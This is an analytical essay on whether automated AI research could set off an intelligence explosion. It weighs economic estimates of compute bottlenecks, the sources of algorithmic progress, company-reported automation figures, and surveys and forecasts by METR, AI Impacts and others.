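A second version of the model gave the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments, and vice versa.

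Neither result is strong. The companies don't publish their research computing, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of leading-size experiments constant, which accounts for much of the second result. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second result could be badly wrong for this reason.

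The first result has a related weakness because it tracks the growth of training runs. Companies may have bought more chips because larger models worked better, not because chips could substitute for staff. As for the ratio itself, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not bias either result, but a ratio this uncertain could easily have changed over ten years.

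### Ways round the shortage

One reply is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, and that the extrapolations from small models to large ones would have to keep improving. Chan and colleagues think this could happen, since researchers already predict the performance of large training runs from very small ones, and AI could work on improving those predictions. They also accept that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

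Another reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. This is persuasive if experiments can keep using models of today's ability. But if they have to use the best models, those models improve by the same factor, and the company can still run only as many full-size tests as before. The reply therefore depends on the same unknown that made Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

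A shortage of computing may also set in late. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a version of the economists' formula in which labour and computing are mild complements, with σ at about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, which rules out infinite growth but not an intelligence explosion.

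The ceiling drops quickly as substitution gets harder. If labour and computing have equal weight in the formula, the ceiling is 32-fold at a σ of 0.83 and twofold at 0.5. A sceptic therefore needs to show that σ is well below 1, not just that computing is a bottleneck, and researchers can't distinguish 0.5 from 0.83 with the available data.

### Algorithms that need bigger computers

Another problem concerns the progress that r is supposed to explain. According to a widely used 2024 estimate, language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the gain came from. They replaced the components of a small modern language model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same error.

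Most of the changes each saved less than half the computation. Together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, they made training 7.9 times more efficient. That is less than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because some improvements partly do the same job. Innovations that the experiments left out might add another factor of less than ten. For small models, that leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

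This seems to be because the most important innovations save more computation at larger scale. The Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy error target and 1/29 to reach a harder one. The trend implies about 1/77 at 2017 computing budgets. The other scale-dependent change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, counted in doublings.

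Suppose nobody had discovered anything after the Transformer and companies had simply bought more chips each year. Algorithmic efficiency would still have seemed to rise every year when measured against the LSTM, but it wouldn't have risen at all when measured against the Transformer. A study that used the LSTM as its baseline would show steady research progress, and its estimate of r would be too high for a world where the stock of chips stops growing.

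The effect could be large. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on this evidence, efficiency in the first stage of training grew about 2.5-fold a year at the leading companies' scale but 1.5-fold at small scale. At those rates, efficiency doubles less than half as often at small scale.

But Gundlach and colleagues' Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, far fewer than leading models, so the larger figures depend on long extrapolations. Their reconstruction also reaches a total gain of 3,360-fold, well short of the older estimate of 22,000-fold. They could have missed some progress, or the older estimate could be wrong.

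Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that need large computers because they expected to have them. A company with a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is reasonable, but it has not been tested at the leading companies, because their computing has never stopped growing for long enough.

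Some of the gains that the statistics attribute to better algorithms may come from better data. Careful filtering of web text can bring a large gain once, but that gain is hard to repeat. AI might be able to produce other kinds of data, such as practice problems with answers that a program can check. Ho and Whitfill say that a software-driven intelligence explosion could look less likely if most progress turned out to come from data, though AI systems that improved the data might still cause one.

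### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a test of whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measure ability with Epoch AI's combined index of many tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The condition is

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1.

The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computation. Ten times as much computation adds about 15 points, and the researchers assume that algorithms ten times as efficient would add as many. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and they estimate that research effort has too.

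With these values, each ECI point has to raise research effort by 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made research four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff survey suggests, the average gain was about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). Even this is below 15%, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

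The verdict depends heavily on r. In the table below, a loop strength above 1 means that progress accelerates by itself.

| r | Gain needed per ECI point | Loop strength if research is 4 times as productive | If twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 1.9 | 8% | 1.07 | 0.53 |

The loop is still slightly too weak to pass the threshold if r is 1.5, but it has already passed it if r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central value for language models. The latter result holds only if the survey figure is right.

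That figure covers people's work, which is only part of research effort. If labour is a third of the research budget, making staff four times as productive raises total effort by about 60%. The gain per point is then 3%, and the loop strength at an r of 1 is only 0.19.

A newer estimate of progress has the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that puts the growth of efficiency at tenfold a year once all stages of training are included. With research effort still tripling, r would be about 2.1, and 7% per point would be enough. But that rate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration. Training computation has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so the formula implies that a tenfold annual gain in efficiency should improve the best models by about 25 ECI points a year. A threefold gain implies about 17, much closer to the actual trend of about 14.

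The 9% figure is also an average over a period when AI was quickly becoming more useful. If research productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first eight points and to four times its starting level over the next eight, the recent gain would be about 13% per point, close to the threshold even at an r of 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to keep increasing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in their note for METR. The calibration is most useful as a list of what to measure, since plausible inputs give loop strengths from 0.2 to above 1.

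### What the companies report

The companies' own figures show AI quickly taking over research work. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

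All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The figures also measure activity. An engineer with an AI assistant may merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, because the extra code may be longer or less important.

Even taking the 26% figure at face value, if that share of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, research would be only about 35% faster. This fits with Anthropic's own finding that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. But the share rose so fast that the August figure may soon be out of date.

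OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small. If it went from 0.05% to 5%, for example, 95% of the computing still went to other things. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much AI companies spend on running automated researchers. The rise shows that OpenAI expects these agents to be worth running on chips it could have used for experiments.

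If AI were already speeding up research greatly, models should eventually start improving faster. In Epoch AI's tracking, the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, without a clear acceleration. Progress did speed up in 2024, but that was before AI agents were doing much research. Ramez Naam makes the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), where he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, despite what the company says about automation.

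The steady trend is good evidence against the strongest claims about AI's contribution so far. A fourfold increase in research effort lasting a year or more would be hard to miss. The trend is weaker evidence about a recent change, because a model released in September reflects research done many months earlier.

Progress could also be constant even if AI is contributing to it. With an r of 1, research effort has to triple every year to keep efficiency tripling. AI may be supplying part of that growth, and if so, the trend would have slowed without it. The flat results Naam points to may also resemble the high jumper's years of zero scores before a sudden rise.

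Better data would narrow the disagreement more than better models of growth would. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to groups of researchers and seeing how much each group discovers. Companies may find this too expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or twice both. If managers thought that doubling the staff alone would achieve almost as much as doubling everything, the computing objection would be much weaker. Companies also already know how they divide research spending between people, experiments and automated researchers, and could publish those figures.

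## Surveys and forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Outsiders can't see most of the data inside AI companies, but they can ask informed people for their expectations. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

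The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which does the same faster and better, until the process no longer needs people. Only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself this way, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 also gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven brought up limits on computing, and five brought up data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

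Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Company staff said they had seen earlier arguments against fast progress proved wrong, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

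Both groups may be biased. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, which also need to impress investors, while academics gain standing by criticising. Company staff do have information that others lack, but the fast progress they described can happen without a strong feedback loop.

The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom didn't take part. The team found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews therefore don't show that 80% of AI researchers consider automated research an urgent risk.

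### AI Impacts' surveys

AI Impacts has asked a much larger group more precise questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports answers from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. Each researcher answered only some of the questions.

In one question, respondents rated how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. The median answer was "even chance", defined as 41–60%, the same as in 2016.

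Two other questions were about the period after "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median answers and the year by which respondents as a group thought there was a 50% chance that such machines would exist.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Technological progress dramatically faster after 2 years / 30 years | Machines vastly better than people at all professions after 2 years / 30 years |
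|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 20% / 80% | 10% / 50% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 20% / 80% | 10% / 60% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 20% / 80% | 10% / 60% |

Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which survey respondents expected human-level AI became 14 years earlier, but how fast they expected AI to improve afterwards hardly changed. They don't seem to have become more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

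AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the date had moved to 2042. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits.

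Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought there was a substantial chance of one. That summary is fair, but the survey questions don't quite match the definitions used here. Machines that beat people at every task, including surgery and house wiring, would be well past human-level AI, which here means AI that matches a skilled AI researcher. An explosion could begin and end before such machines existed. The 10% figure is therefore evidence mainly against an explosion that takes AI far beyond people, and less against a short one. The question about the argument itself covers technology in general, so someone could expect AI software to improve ten times faster and still reject the argument because drug trials and building factories would take as long as before.

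Wording also has a large effect on the dates. The 2023 date was 2047 when AI Impacts asked about automating all tasks and 2116 when it asked about automating all occupations, although the two questions are nearly the same. Respondents asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence by given years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those asked for the year it would reach a given probability put it 17 years away. Only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines would arrive. This suggests that enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample, but it also makes the answers less informed than the respondents' expertise might suggest.

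### A threefold acceleration by 2029

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey about acceleration itself. They surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, whom METR calls experts, and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

They forecast the growth of "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computation of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. METR asked for the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year, for example, it would have grown a millionfold over those six years. Matching that in two years would take thousandfold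 growth each year.

The experts gave a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing was unlikely to speed up much, and that improvements made after the first stage of training were the most likely to do so.

METR also asked what participants would expect if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability that the pace would triple in time rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

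The deadline accounts for some of this doubt. The two years have to end before 2029, so they must begin by the start of 2027. An acceleration that started in mid-2028 would almost certainly come too late. But growth could meet METR's condition without any feedback loop if companies bought enough chips. With only 18 participants, a few different answers could have changed the medians considerably.

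The experts and superforecasters agreed about the pace of AI but not about its effects. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The two groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached general human ability, while the superforecasters disagreed among themselves about that.

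### Named forecasts

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated about a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark sees work that outsiders don't, but his company benefits when investors expect rapid progress. His forecast doesn't cover how much better each successor would be or how long it would take to build.

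Scott Alexander, a blogger with no AI company to promote, treats these questions separately. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives no figure for the speed of self-improvement, which he calls one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He thinks it might "go vertical" or stall for lack of chips, and suspects that nobody else knows either, because there has never been a time when research talent was so much more plentiful than computing power.

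Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, has been more definite. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself and produces superintelligence during that year. By spring 2026, the group's forecasting model, using his settings, gave June 2028 as the date for the full automation of coding. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as writing a few months later that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Neither statement includes a probability, and Cotra's "naively" is an important qualification.

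The most influential new evidence was a METR report of 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic had earlier found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of that pace. The new estimate is hard to check because Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying the data could help competitors. The estimate also rests on well-specified tests, the kind of work AI agents do best.

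Later that month OpenAI published richer data on its own models and found only a small increase on a similar measure. The difference between the two companies may be real, or the measure may be unreliable. Even if METR is right, a doubled pace falls short of the threefold acceleration in its pilot, and the pace could stay at the new level. Still, a doubling is a larger effect than the calculations from earlier in 2026 suggested, so forecasters who raised their estimates had a reason to.

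However, the alarmed forecasters don't provide many independent opinions. Mother Jones describes a small community whose members include Cotra and her husband, Paul Christiano, now a board member at OpenAI. People who read the same reports and talk to one another can all make the same mistake. Mother Jones also found that most of this community still expected the extreme risks to be years away, not months.

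### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about it, describing it as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human intervention. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% said this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. The respondents may have largely agreed about what AI could do and disagreed about how much human intervention the definition allows. Clark's definition is much stricter and, as Cunningham and colleagues note, covers only full automation.

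Clark's 60% and the METR experts' 20% can also both be reasonable, because they are forecasts of differently defined events. A system that could build its own successor might arrive in late 2028, after METR's deadline, and might never triple the pace of progress. Comparing such numbers in headlines confuses a date for human-level AI with a forecast of what happens next.

Forecasters also disagree about how far good ideas can make up for scarce chips, and the available data aren't enough to settle the question. Even small differences in assumptions can change a forecast substantially. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland explained on the AI Futures Project's site why they got different dates from the same model. Kokotajlo assumed that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 months, while Lifland assumed 4.5. Using Lifland's doubling time alone moved Kokotajlo's date for automated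 coding from June to October 2028. Using Lifland's higher estimate of the task length required for full automation moved it to December 2029.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model had moved the group's median date for automated coding by three to five years since April 2025. Those changes affected the group's views more than all the new evidence from the same period.

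### How good are the forecasters?

Forecasters have often been too cautious about AI. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test then had only 15 hard problems. Earlier models had together solved three of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no earlier model had solved. AI's abilities therefore improved less than the top score did, but the experts had still expected that improvement to take years.

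People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. Early in 2026, the best measured model could complete software tasks of about five hours half the time, and one forecaster predicted that this task length would rise to about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the forecaster published an essay called *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

These errors are a good reason to expect human-level AI sooner than the surveys suggest, but a much weaker reason to expect an intelligence explosion after it. Faster progress brings forward the date when AI can do AI research, but it doesn't change how much each improvement contributes to the next. The METR pilot shows the difference, since the experts' forecast hardly moved when they assumed that AI had already surpassed people at month-long research projects. People who underestimate progress may also underestimate feedback,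 out of the same general caution, but nobody can check this because there has been no past intelligence explosion to predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises the same problem about forecasts of human-level AI, where experts have no track record either.

METR's question will have an answer by the start of 2029, so its forecasts can be scored. Nobody will be able to score the answers to AI Impacts' question in the same way, because it has no date and "broadly correct" could mean many things.
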